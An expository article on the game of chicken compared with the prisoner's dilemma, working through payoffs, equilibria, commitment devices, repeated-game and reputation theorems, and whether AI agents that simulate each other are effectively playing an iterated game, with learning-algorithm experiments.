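# Iterated chicken: repeating the game, repeatedly modelling the opponent, and what each means for commitments between AI agents

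## Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and two senses of "iterated"

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who swerves while the other holds course is the "chicken", and if neither swerves, both may die. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to this contest. Biologists study the same game as hawk–dove, in which two animals want the same resource and each can fight for it or back off. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) traces the game back at least to the Homeric era.

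People usually explain chicken by comparing it with a more famous game, the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each prisoner gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent.

In an "iterated" game, the same players ordinarily play each other repeatedly. Some people who think about AI agents also use the word when players meet only once but reason in rounds about what the other will do, given what the other expects of them, and so on. These two kinds of iteration may or may not lead to the same behaviour, and the answer could differ between chicken and the prisoner's dilemma.

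### One cell apart

In both games, the players simultaneously choose to *swerve* or *go straight*. In the prisoner's dilemma, swerving is usually called *cooperating* and going straight is called *defecting*. The payoffs below come from *The Game Theory of Blackmail*, a 2019 AI Alignment Forum post in which Linda Linsefors proposed studying iterated chicken. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

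Chicken:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −2 | −10, −10 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

The two games differ only in the bottom right cell, where both players go straight. If the other player swerves, going straight yields 1 and swerving yields 0 in both games, so a player is tempted to go straight. If the other player goes straight, swerving yields −2 in both games. Going straight yields −1 in the dilemma, so the best reply is to go straight, but it yields −10 in chicken, so the best reply is to swerve.

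The order of the payoffs distinguishes chicken from the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes T for the temptation to defect alone, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection and S for the "sucker" payoff of cooperating alone, and defines the dilemma by T > R > P > S. Chicken swaps the last two, giving T > R > S > P. *Modal Chicken*, a post about chicken between programs, draws the same distinction. The crash need not be catastrophic. With the numbers above, any crash payoff below −2 makes the game chicken, whether it is −3 or −1,000, and any crash payoff between −2 and 0 makes it a prisoner's dilemma.

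Changing that one cell also changes how much a player needs to know about the opponent. Let *q* be the probability that the other player goes straight. In the dilemma, swerving has an average payoff of −2*q*, and going straight has an average payoff of (1 − *q*) − *q*, which is 1 − 2*q*. Going straight is therefore better by exactly 1, whatever *q* is. This means it strictly dominates swerving, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player can work this out knowing only their own payoffs. In chicken, the average payoff for swerving is still −2*q*, but for going straight it is (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which is 1 − 11*q*. The difference is now 1 − 9*q*, so going straight is better if *q* is below 1/9 and swerving is better if *q* is above it.

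A chicken player therefore needs a forecast of the opponent, and the forecast has to be good enough to tell a chance of 5% from one of 15%. In a single prisoner's dilemma against someone who chooses independently, a forecast is useless, since no forecast changes the best action. (It stops being useless once the opponent's choice depends on one's own, as it can when the opponent is able to read one's program.)

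### What happens in a single play

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection, in the bottom right cell. A player who changes alone from that cell drops from −1 to −2. In every other cell, a player who is swerving gains 1 by going straight instead. Neither player has a reason to stay in the top left cell, even though both prefer it to the bottom right.

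In chicken, the top left cell fails for the same reason, since either player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by going straight. The bottom right cell also fails, since either player can raise theirs from −10 to −2 by swerving. The other two cells, where one player goes straight and the other swerves, are the two pure equilibria. The player going straight would drop from 1 to 0 by switching, and the player swerving would drop from −2 to −10. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which they go straight.

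There is a third equilibrium, in which each player goes straight with probability 1/9. This is the threshold worked out above, at which swerving and going straight have the same expected payoff, so neither player can gain by changing their own odds. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives the general probability of swerving as S/(T + S − R) when the crash payoff is 0. Adding 10 to every payoff in the running game meets that condition without changing the incentives. This gives T = 11, R = 10 and S = 8, so the probability of swerving is 8/9, consistent with going straight with probability 1/9.

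In 81 plays of this mixed equilibrium, the players on average both swerve 64 times, one gives way to the other 16 times, and they crash once. Each player averages −2/9 per play, which is worse than the 0 each would get if both always swerved. Somewhat perversely, a worse crash would leave both players better off in equilibrium. If a crash gave each player −100 instead of −10, each would go straight with probability 1/99 and average −2/99, because fear of the crash would make them go straight so much less often that it would more than offset the greater harm.

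The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium the players should expect. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (2012) concludes that in a one-shot game the players have no way to tell who should take which role, so any of the payoffs may occur. If each player aims for the equilibrium they prefer, they crash. If each cautiously aims for the other one, they both swerve, and each regrets not having gone straight.

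Biologists favour a refinement called evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population plays it, a small number of players with a different strategy cannot spread. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* notes that in chicken only the mixed equilibrium passes this test. The test suits a large population whose members are paired at random, but it is much less informative about two particular agents who may have information about each other.

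The same paper proposes a different solution, called co-action, for agents in perfectly symmetric positions. Each agent assumes that the other, being in the same situation with the same powers of reasoning, will settle on the same probabilities. Each therefore looks for the *q* that is best if both use it, rather than the best reply to a fixed *q*. In the running game, the average payoff when both go straight with probability *q* is −*q* − 9*q*², which is highest at *q* = 0, so both swerve. The same reasoning leads two players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where the average is −*q*. In both games, it assumes that the other player's choice changes with one's own. Two robots running the same software might satisfy this assumption, but two strangers in cars generally do not, so they are still tempted to go straight against an opponent who swerves.

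In the running game, the lopsided outcomes are wasteful, because the two players together get −1 when only one swerves and 0 when both do. Taking turns would average −1/2 each per meeting, so a pair who could trust each other would do better to swerve every time. In the version that *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* calls Strong Chicken, the lopsided outcome gives 10 to one player and 1 to the other, while mutual cooperation gives 4 to each, so a pair who met regularly would do better to take turns.

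### Why a commitment wins one game and not the other

Thinking harder about the opponent does not obviously help a chicken player. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) asked who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver should back up if the other won't, but the other's intentions depend on the same calculation, so the reasoning is circular: "He thinks I will because he thinks I think he thinks so." Schelling turned instead to tactics by which a player irreversibly and visibly gives up some freedom of choice, leaving the other to decide how to respond.

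His example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he merely says that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more is now worse for him than walking away, and the seller, who can see the bet, has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

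The same device works in chicken if the bet is large enough. Suppose a driver agrees to forfeit an amount *f* if she swerves. Under the running payoffs, she already prefers to go straight against an opponent who swerves. Against one who goes straight, she gets −10 from crashing and −2 − *f* from swerving, so she prefers to crash if *f* exceeds 8. Going straight is then her best action whatever her opponent does. An opponent who sees this and cares about his own payoff swerves, so she gets 1, he gets −2, and she never pays the forfeit. A cruder way to commit is to tear out the steering wheel and hold it out of the window.

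The commitment doesn't have to be perfectly convincing. By the threshold above, the opponent does best to swerve as soon as he puts the chance that she goes straight above 1/9. But he does have to know about the commitment. If she removes her steering wheel without telling anyone, she limits her own options without influencing his choice. The commitment also loses its force if she can quietly put the wheel back, or if the opponent can persuade the third party to cancel the bet. Schelling raises the second possibility, noting that the seller of the house might offer the holder of the bet a modest sum to release the buyer.

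In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same irrevocable commitment to go straight achieves nothing, because the player was going to go straight anyway. Her opponent also goes straight with or without the commitment, and both get −1. An unconditional commitment to swerve leaves her worse off, since the opponent still goes straight and she gets −2. A conditional commitment to swerve if and only if the other player swerves could help. An opponent facing it gets 0 for swerving and −1 for going straight, and so swerves. But to follow this rule, a player must detect or predict the opponent's action before acting, and two prisoners in separate cells have no way to do so.

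The winning move in chicken fails if both players make it. Schelling imagines negotiators who bargain by letter, where an offer binds the sender once signed but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If two letters cross in the post, both parties can be committed to incompatible positions, and there is no sale. In chicken, two drivers who each tore out the steering wheel before seeing what the other had done get −10 each.

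### Repeating the game, and repeating the thought

*Elements of Game Theory* links this kind of commitment to reputation, since others will swerve for a player whose past behaviour shows a willingness to risk the crash. Because reputation depends on past behaviour, it leads to iteration in the ordinary sense of repeating the game.

Two delivery robots from different companies meet every morning in a lane too narrow for both. Each can pull into a doorway (swerve) or drive on (go straight). A robot that pulls in loses time, and a collision damages both machines but does not destroy them. This is a repeated game, in which the same two players play a single game, the *stage game*, round after round. They see what happened and receive a payoff in every round. If robot A drives on at robot B on Monday, B can respond on Tuesday, so A has a reason to consider that response when it chooses on Monday.

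The prisoner's dilemma began in this repeated form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it one hundred times in early 1950, to see whether people would settle on the outcome now called a Nash equilibrium. The colleagues did not defect every time. John Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, objected that this result doesn't show whether defection is rational in a single play. A series of one hundred plays is a different game, with different strategies and possibly different equilibria. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

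Suppose two other delivery robots meet in the lane only once, so neither has earlier or later meetings to take into account. Each robot has a copy of the other's code. Before it reaches the lane, robot A can run B's program to see how B behaves, and B's program may in turn run A's. A may simulate what B does if A drives on and what B does if A pulls in, then choose its own action based on both results. This is *iterated modelling*, which means many rounds of reasoning about a game that is played only once. Researchers have a well-developed theory for players of this kind. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview with one of these researchers, covers programs that simulate each other and programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour.

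The second pair of robots can behave much like robots responding to the past. If A's program pulls in only when its simulation of B pulls in, then B has a reason to be the kind of program that pulls in, much as the robot in the daily game has a reason to behave well on Monday. But the second pair have never lost time in a doorway or been damaged in a crash, and a simulated collision doesn't carry the loss of 10 that a real one does.

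### Where the question comes from

Linsefors came to chicken through blackmail, which she argued has essentially the same structure. In both, one side threatens to do something that would hurt both sides unless the other gives in. She said she did not know what to do about the problem, but suggested studying iterated chicken because of an argument by Abram Demski. If agents are simulating each other, she wrote, this is "sort of equivalent" to playing an iterated game. She asked readers what the winning strategy in iterated chicken would be, and said she might run a tournament to find out.

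She relied on an argument from Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). Demski argues that an agent facing a decision can study similar but easier problems, including the same game between players who have had less time to think, and treat the results as if they were earlier rounds. This lets agents use strategies from repeated play in a game that happens only once. In his example, the prisoner's dilemma, they can cooperate by playing tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move). He mentions chicken only in passing, saying that a player would, in a sense, rather be the one whose choice comes first in the order of reasoning.

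A commenter under Linsefors's post thought that mutually modelling each other's single-shot strategies is different from iterating the game, so Demski's argument need not make iterated chicken relevant to blackmail between very capable AI systems. A second reader objected to the repeated game itself, because a crash in the traditional contest probably kills the drivers, which ends the series and may wipe out everything won before. That objection is correct for cars at full speed, but a repeated game with a crash payoff of −10 in every round describes collisions that both sides survive, like those of the delivery robots.

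The first objection is more fundamental, and "sort of" doesn't settle it. Kovarik (2024) has since formally investigated what follows if AI agents can simulate each other during a strategic interaction, and connects the subject to the theory of repeated games. But that connection may hold only under some conditions, and Demski's two examples point in different directions. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that looks at its opponent before choosing can cooperate only with opponents that cooperate. In chicken, an agent that looks first may find that its opponent will go straight no matter what, and then its best reply is to swerve and take the −2. We therefore need to find out whether agents that model each other are playing a repeated game in any exact sense, and whether what is true of the prisoner's dilemma here is also true of chicken.

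## What repetition changes in each game

The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight a player gives the next round relative to this one. The higher it is, the more the player should care about how the other will respond tomorrow. It can also stand for the chance that another round follows. If two delivery robots meet every morning, and each day there is a 10% chance that one company permanently changes its route, δ is 0.9. A player who gets *x* in every round gets *x*/(1 − δ) in total. Multiplying a total by 1 − δ therefore gives an average per round, which is easier to compare with the payoffs of a single play.

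### How badly a player can do

A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold them to when the player responds as well as possible. In both games, an opponent does the most harm by going straight every time. The best reply is to go straight too in the dilemma, which gives a minmax payoff of −1, and to swerve in chicken, which gives −2. An opponent can't do more harm by randomising. Against an opponent who goes straight with probability *q*, a dilemma player can get 1 − 2*q*, and a chicken player can get the larger of −2*q* and 1 − 11*q*. Both are lowest when *q* is 1.

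No equilibrium can give a player less than their minmax payoff on average, because the player could do better by choosing the best reply in each round. The *folk theorem* is the result that nearly everything above this floor is possible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version for two players. For any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by some mixture of actions, and that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game has those averages if the players are patient enough. The equilibrium is also *subgame perfect*, meaning that the strategies are best replies to each other after every possible history, including one in which somebody has broken the pattern. This rules out bluffing, since a player would want to carry out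 any threat they make in such an equilibrium.

Suppose robot A drives on every morning and robot B always pulls into a doorway, so B gets −2 each round. This can't be an equilibrium of the repeated dilemma at any discount factor, because B could get −1 a round by driving on as well. B could tolerate being exploited on at most half the mornings if both robots pulled in on the rest, and A would then average at most 1/2.

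In chicken, the same arrangement is an equilibrium at every discount factor, however little the players care about the future. A already gets the highest payoff in the game, and B would do worse by causing a crash. Repeating a stage-game equilibrium in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game, so this result doesn't depend on the folk theorem.

No equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves a player worse off than a single play, in which both get −1. There is no such guarantee in repeated chicken, where repetition makes mutual restraint possible but one player can also end up taking the worse role in every round.

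### What it takes to deter an offence

Suppose both players have been swerving, so each gets 0 per round. Either could get 1 by going straight this round, so for both to keep swerving, something has to outweigh that gain.

In the dilemma, the simplest deterrent is for both players to go straight forever after an offence. The offender gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, a total loss worth δ/(1 − δ) now, so offending brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a version of the dilemma with the same threshold, where the only equilibrium for δ below 1/2 is for both players to defect in every round. The punishment is easy to carry out because, as Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games*, the dilemma's one-shot equilibrium already gives everyone their minmax payoff, so a player who expects the other to go straight wants to do the same.

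In chicken, the players can punish an offender by switching permanently to the equilibrium in which the offender always swerves and the victim always goes straight. Permanent crashes wouldn't work in the same way, since either player would rather swerve. The offender gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, the later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ), so a δ of 1/3 is enough to deter the offence. This punishment is subgame perfect too, because neither player gains by changing alone after the switch. Restraint therefore seems easier to sustain in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma.

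I think this comparison is misleading, because the punishment works only if the offender submits to it. After taking advantage of the other player, he has to let her take advantage of him indefinitely. If he goes straight instead, she gets −10 in each round she punishes him, when she could get −2 by giving in. Suppose she expects him to hold out for *n* rounds and then swerve for good. Standing firm gives her an average of −10(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ, so it is worthwhile only if δⁿ is at least 8/11. With a discount factor of 1/3, she shouldn't accept even one crash. She should accept one if δ is at least 0.73, up to three if it is 0.9, and up to 31 if it is 0.99. The offender can do the same calculation, and if he expects her to give in first, he has no reason to submit.

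In an equilibrium, each player correctly predicts the other's strategy. But two players who have just disagreed about who should swerve may well disagree again.

Other punishments require less submission from the offender but more patience from both players. After an offence, the players could switch permanently to the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes straight with probability 1/9 and averages −2/9. The offender then loses (2/9)δ/(1 − δ), which offsets the gain of 1 only if δ is at least 9/11. Friedman had earlier proved a folk theorem with punishments of this kind, in which players return to a one-shot equilibrium after any offence.

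In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to normal play. If either fails to punish, the punishment starts again. In chicken, one round can be enough, so the players respond to an offence with a single deliberate crash and then go back to swerving. A player who swerves out of the crash gets −2 instead of −10 today, but has to crash tomorrow. Crashing today is at least as good if 10 ≤ 2 + 10δ, that is, if δ is at least 4/5.

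| Game | What happens after an offence | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | Both go straight forever | 1/2 |
| Chicken | The offender swerves and the victim goes straight forever | 1/3 |
| Chicken | One deliberate crash, then both swerve again | 4/5 |
| Chicken | Both go straight with probability 1/9 forever | 9/11 |

The games also differ when the players know which round is the last. In the dilemma, both players defect in the last round whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin note that defection in every round is the only equilibrium, but that games with several one-shot equilibria can avoid this result.

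In chicken, two rounds can be enough to get both players to yield in the first. Suppose two robots will meet on Monday and Tuesday and care equally about both days. If both pull in on Monday, they play the mixed equilibrium on Tuesday. If only one drives on, that robot has to pull in on Tuesday while the other drives on. Driving on alone on Monday gains a robot 1 but lowers its Tuesday payoff from −2/9 to −2, a loss of 16/9, so both pull in on Monday. This works only if a robot that drove on alone on Monday would accept having to pull in on Tuesday.

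### Tit-for-tat against someone who never swerves

Against an opponent who always goes straight, a tit-for-tat player loses 2 in the first round of either game, then copies him and goes straight from then on. Her undiscounted totals over ten rounds compare with those of two simpler strategies as follows.

| Strategy against an opponent who always goes straight | Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −11 | −92 |
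| Always swerve | −20 | −20 |
| Always go straight | −10 | −100 |

In the dilemma, tit-for-tat scores only 1 less than the best possible reply, because the player was exploited once before she retaliated. In chicken, it scores 72 less than giving in. The retaliation also hurts the opponent, who gets −89 instead of the 10 he would get if she always swerved. So the threat might well deter an opponent who believed it and could change his behaviour. But once it has failed to deter him, she would prefer not to carry it out, so it isn't credible in the strict sense.

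Tit-for-tat has a milder version of this problem in the dilemma. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been swerving and one of them goes straight once. The victim retaliates, the offender copies that, and they take turns exploiting each other. From the retaliation on, the victim gets 1, −2, 1, −2 and so on, worth (1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ²) in total. If she let the first offence pass, she would get 0 in every round instead. Tit-for-tat deters the offence only if δ is at least 1/2, but whenever δ is above 1/2, the victim would rather forgive it.

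The calculation is the same in chicken because these two players never go straight together. In the dilemma, the players can fix the problem by replacing tit-for-tat with the threat of permanent mutual defection, which is credible. Permanent mutual crashing is not a credible threat in chicken, so the players would need one of the more delicate punishments above. If two tit-for-tat players in chicken ever crash by accident, they crash in every later round because each copies the other's last move. Either could do better by swerving, whatever the discount factor.

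### Reputation with a series of strangers

A player may carry out a threat that leaves her worse off than giving in would, if doing so changes what later opponents expect. The standard example is a chain store that faces a different potential competitor in each town. If a competitor enters, the store can fight, which hurts both, or accommodate it. Fighting the last competitor is pointless because there is no later competitor to deter, so the store accommodates it. But then fighting the second-to-last is pointless too, and by the same argument the store never fights. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, points out the odd result that even if the store has fought the first hundred entrants, the next one should still expect it not to fight.

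In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, resolved this paradox by adding a small chance that the store is a type that always fights. An ordinary store then has a reason to act like that type, so competitors stay away until close to the end.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a much more general result. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and can see her past actions. The opponents assign some positive probability, however small, to her being a type that always takes the action she would most like to commit to. If her discount factor is close enough to 1, her payoff in any Nash equilibrium is close to or above what she would get by committing to that action.

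Suppose robot A works in the same lane for years and meets a different robot each morning. Every newcomer knows A's record, and at the start they put a 1% probability on A being stubborn, meaning that it always drives on. As in a single game of chicken, a newcomer drives on only if it thinks the probability that A will drive on is 1/9 or less. If both drive on and crash, the next newcomer updates the probability that A is stubborn by Bayes' rule. Since a stubborn robot was certain to drive on, this means dividing the old probability by the probability that A would drive on, which was 1/9 or less, so the result is at least nine times larger. One crash raises it from 1% to at least 9%, and a second raises it to at least 81%. After that, no newcomer will drive on, so if A always drives on, it crashes at most twice.

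Wolitzky gives the general limit on rounds of resistance as log(prior)/log(threshold), which here is log(0.01)/log(1/9), or about 2.1. The limit grows slowly as the prior shrinks. A prior of one in a million allows at most six rounds.

In the worst case, both crashes come first, and A averages −10(1 − δ²) + δ², or 11δ² − 10. This is 0.78 if δ is 0.99, and it is better than the 0 from mutual restraint if δ is above about 0.95. An A that isn't stubborn can still choose to drive on every time, so no equilibrium can give it less than this worst-case average. Without the 1% chance that A is stubborn, a very patient A could average anything between −2 and 1, by the formula for games against short-lived opponents in *Lecture 1* (Pei, 2023). The 1% chance rules out nearly all of that range.

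Pei also corrects some common misunderstandings of the theorem. It doesn't imply that opponents become convinced that A is stubborn. They may expect any A to drive on, stubborn or not, in which case they always pull in, learn nothing from its behaviour, and continue to put the probability that A is stubborn at 1%. The theorem also doesn't imply that an ordinary A drives on every time, since it only sets a minimum for A's payoff.

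A reputation for going straight is also unusually easy to keep. Wolitzky discusses a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that many reputations eventually disappear when opponents see only noisy signals of a player's behaviour. For example, a firm known for quality is tempted to cut corners now and then, and customers eventually notice. But the result applies only if the player would like to break the commitment once opponents respond to it, and A has no temptation to swerve if everyone swerves for A.

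Against strangers in the dilemma, a reputation for one fixed action is useless to A, because each newcomer goes straight whatever it expects A to do. A reputation for going straight gives A −1, which it would get without any reputation, and a reputation for swerving gives it −2. Levine and Fudenberg's theorem still holds, but it guarantees A only a payoff close to −1.

A reputation for a rule of response, such as tit-for-tat, would help in the prisoner's dilemma, but only if the opponent will still be playing when the response comes. Wolitzky reports that when the same two players meet a known number of times, a small chance that each is committed to tit-for-tat can lead them to cooperate until the last few rounds. This result depends on which commitments the players think possible. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can obtain essentially any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing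 the right kind of "crazy" opponent. The 1989 result is more robust because it requires only that the useful commitment be among the possibilities.

### When both players are patient

Now suppose A meets the same robot B every morning, and B cares about the future too. Even if B is sure that A will keep driving on as long as B resists, it might still resist if it worries that A would treat it even worse once it gave in. A can't dispel this worry by driving on repeatedly, because B never sees what A does when B stops resisting.

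*Lecture 6* (Pei, 2021) works through an example from Schmidt that uses a game other than chicken. A patient player could guarantee herself 10 per round against short-lived opponents. Against a patient opponent, there is an equilibrium in which she takes exactly the action she would like to commit to but averages only about 1.5, because the opponent responds as she would like only every other round. He suspects that she may be a type that would punish him for responding that way every round, and he never finds out whether she is because he never tries it.

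Chicken avoids this problem. Schmidt (1993) showed in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* that reputation still works if the desired commitment holds the opponent to its minmax payoff. If A always drives on, B gets −2 by pulling in. No later punishment can force B's average payoff below that, so B risks nothing by giving in. But Schmidt's theorem assumes that the player with the reputation is much more patient than the other.

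*Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* (Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer, 2005) extended the result to equally patient players. It also required that the commitment give the first player the best payoff she could get without pushing her opponent below his minmax. Chicken with the running payoffs qualifies, since A gets 1 and B gets −2. A can offer B almost no later reward for resisting now, because an A that is close to winning would abandon its stance only for an average payoff close to 1, and any outcome that gives A nearly 1 leaves B with nearly −2.

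Cripps and colleagues also assumed that only A might be stubborn, which is hard to justify when the two robots are in the same position, because B can try to build the same reputation. Atakan and Ekmekci (2013), in *A two-sided reputation result with long-run players*, showed that if both players may be committed and they meet very frequently, play in games like this approaches a *war of attrition*, in which each holds out hoping the other gives in first.

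A simpler example without stubborn types gives an idea of how much the players can lose. Suppose the first player to swerve alone has to swerve forever, but if both swerve in the same round, both keep swerving. With δ at 0.9, in one equilibrium each player has about a 25% chance of swerving each round. They crash 1.25 times on average, and each averages about −1.5 per round. With δ at 0.99, each has only a 2.7% chance of swerving each round. They crash about 18 times on average, and each averages −1.95 per round, barely better than being exploited from the start. Patience helped A against strangers, but here it makes both players worse off, because each is willing to crash more times for the chance to win.

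In *All-in Fighting*, Barbieri and Serena find something similar in a finite series of battles. Rational players fight as hard as they can in the early battles to look like automatons that always fight that hard. A player benefits only if nobody else acquires the same reputation.

### When a crash ends the series

All this assumes that the players can crash and meet again the next day, which one reader of Linsefors's post doubted. Suppose instead that if they crash, each player loses 10 and the series ends, so both get nothing after that.

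Building a reputation is much harder when a crash is fatal. With a 1% prior, A might have to crash twice before newcomers started to give way, but it wouldn't survive the first crash. If newcomers already think the chance that A drives on is above 1/9, they pull in, so A can drive on without risk and its reputation can still grow. But if they start below 1/9, A has no safe way to change their minds. A single deliberate crash can't serve as a punishment either, because the players can't return to normal behaviour afterwards.

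On the other hand, a threat to crash may become *more* credible. Suppose B knows that A will drive on every morning. B loses 2/(1 − δ) in total if it pulls in forever, but loses 10 only once if it crashes. If δ is above 4/5, B prefers the crash, because it ends the exploitation. In ordinary repeated chicken, B would never prefer to crash against such an opponent. If A had a choice, this threat could deter it from driving on even once, because A would gain 1 today and lose 10 tomorrow, which isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 1/10.

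This assumes that the end of the series is no worse than a series in which both always swerve. Players usually have something else to lose. Let *w* be what each robot earns from deliveries on each later day it stays in service, whoever gives way in the lane. B now prefers the crash only if δ is above 8/(10 − *w*). If *w* is 1, δ must be above 8/9. If *w* is 2 or more, no δ is high enough and B's threat to crash is no longer credible, because even a robot that always pulls in does at least as well as one that is out of service.

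A valuable future also makes a player more cautious in each encounter. Suppose a crash destroys future earnings worth *D* today, and those earnings don't depend on who gives way now. Going straight is then better only if the chance that the opponent goes straight is below 1/(9 + *D*), instead of 1/9. A new robot with *w* = 1 and δ = 0.9 has future earnings worth 9, so its threshold is 1/18. A robot due to be scrapped tomorrow has no future earnings to lose, so its threshold is still 1/9. The effect reverses when a patient player faces a series of strangers and can survive the crashes, because a long future then makes it worth crashing to build a reputation.

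Many real collisions have some chance of ending the series. If that chance is *p*, the threshold becomes 1/(9 + *pD*), and A can again build a reputation, but only by taking that risk. With *p* at 10%, A has an 81% chance of surviving the two crashes it may need.

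## How programs, people and language models play repeated chicken

In theory, repeated chicken can lead to anything from lasting restraint to a long run of crashes. The outcome depends on the players, so researchers have had learning algorithms, students' programs, people and language models play the game.

### A learner against a bully

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) paired learning algorithms with fixed strategies designed to exploit a learner. In their chicken game, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Their prisoner's dilemma also gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

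The learners used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much each action is worth. After every round, the learner moves its estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the sum of the payoff it just received and 0.9 times its highest estimate for the next round. It then takes the action with the higher estimate, except in 10% of rounds, when it chooses at random in case the other action has become better. One version has no memory, while the other remembers its own last action and keeps separate estimates for the rounds after it swerved and the rounds after it went straight.

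The first fixed strategy, Bully, works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions. It then picks the action that gives it the highest payoff given that reply, and repeats it forever. In the running chicken example, Bully would get −2 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so it goes straight. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defects.

The second, Godfather, looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs. It plays its action from the pair if the opponent played the other one in the previous round. Otherwise, it limits the opponent to the minmax payoff, even if this hurts Godfather more than the opponent. In both games, the pair is mutual swerving and the punishment is going straight, so Godfather plays tit-for-tat.

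Littman and Stone ran each pairing for 30,000 rounds, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds. The figures for Bully and Godfather below are their own payoffs, not the learner's.

| Pairing | Chicken | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Bully against a learner without memory | 3.38 | 1.20 |
| Bully against a learner with memory | 3.37 | 1.20 |
| Godfather against a learner without memory | 2.85 | 1.38 |
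| Godfather against a learner with memory | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Two learners without memory | 2.45 | 1.18 |
| Two learners with memory | 2.87 | 1.20 |

Bully does best in chicken because the learner learns that crashing yields 1 and swerving yields 1.5, so it settles on swerving. The learner still goes straight at random in about 5% of rounds, so Bully gets slightly less than 3.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner settles on defecting against Bully, and both end up near the payoff for mutual defection.

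Godfather gets a learner with memory to cooperate in both games. With the chicken payoffs used so far, if the learner swerved last round, Godfather will swerve now. The learner can get 1 by going straight, but Godfather will then go straight in the next round, when the learner can do no better than −2. With the next round weighted at 0.9, going straight is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the learner prefers to keep swerving for 0. A learner without memory can't connect the punishment with what it did a round earlier.

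Two of the chicken results were unexpected. Two learners with memory mostly swerved, and so did the learner without memory when it faced Godfather. The learners seem to swerve for a while, then try going straight and get a higher payoff. Eventually the opponent adapts or retaliates, and they go back to swerving. This cycle repeats every few dozen rounds. When two learners without memory play each other, one usually ends up yielding, and which one yields varies randomly from run to run.

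Bully is a riskier strategy when a crash is worse. Suppose a learner in the running game has settled on swerving but still goes straight at random in a share *e* of rounds. Bully then averages 1 − 11*e*. Godfather copies the learner's previous action, so it also goes straight in a share *e* of rounds and averages −*e* − 9*e*². When *e* is 5%, Bully averages 0.45 and Godfather averages −0.07. Their averages are equal when *e* is 1/9, the same threshold as in a single game.

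Bully also does badly against players who won't learn. Two Bullies crash in every round, and Bully and Godfather crash in every round after the first. Suppose a company has to choose between Bully and Godfather for a robot that will play a long series against each of many others. If we ignore the learners' random choices, Bully earns an average of 1 more per round than Godfather against a learner, and 10 less against a Godfather. Against a Bully, both average −10. So Bully is the better choice only if learners outnumber Godfathers by more than ten to one.

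Littman and Stone point out that two clever opponents will each try to convince the other that they won't back down, which is itself a kind of chicken. Whoever puts off learning for longer wins. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player gains nothing by refusing to learn from a Godfather.

### Accidents and retaliation

Physical robots make mistakes even when they aren't experimenting. A wheel may slip, or a robot may start to pull in too late. Researchers call this *noise*, and usually model it as a fixed chance in every round that a player's action flips to the other one.

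If one of two tit-for-tat robots drives on by accident, they start taking turns exploiting each other. A second accident either restores mutual restraint or starts daily crashes that last until a third accident. In a long enough series, the robots spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells, however rare the accidents are. In the running dilemma, they average −0.5, which is better than the −1 from permanent mutual defection. In chicken, they average −2.75, and a robot that always gave way would do better, getting about −2 even against a Bully.

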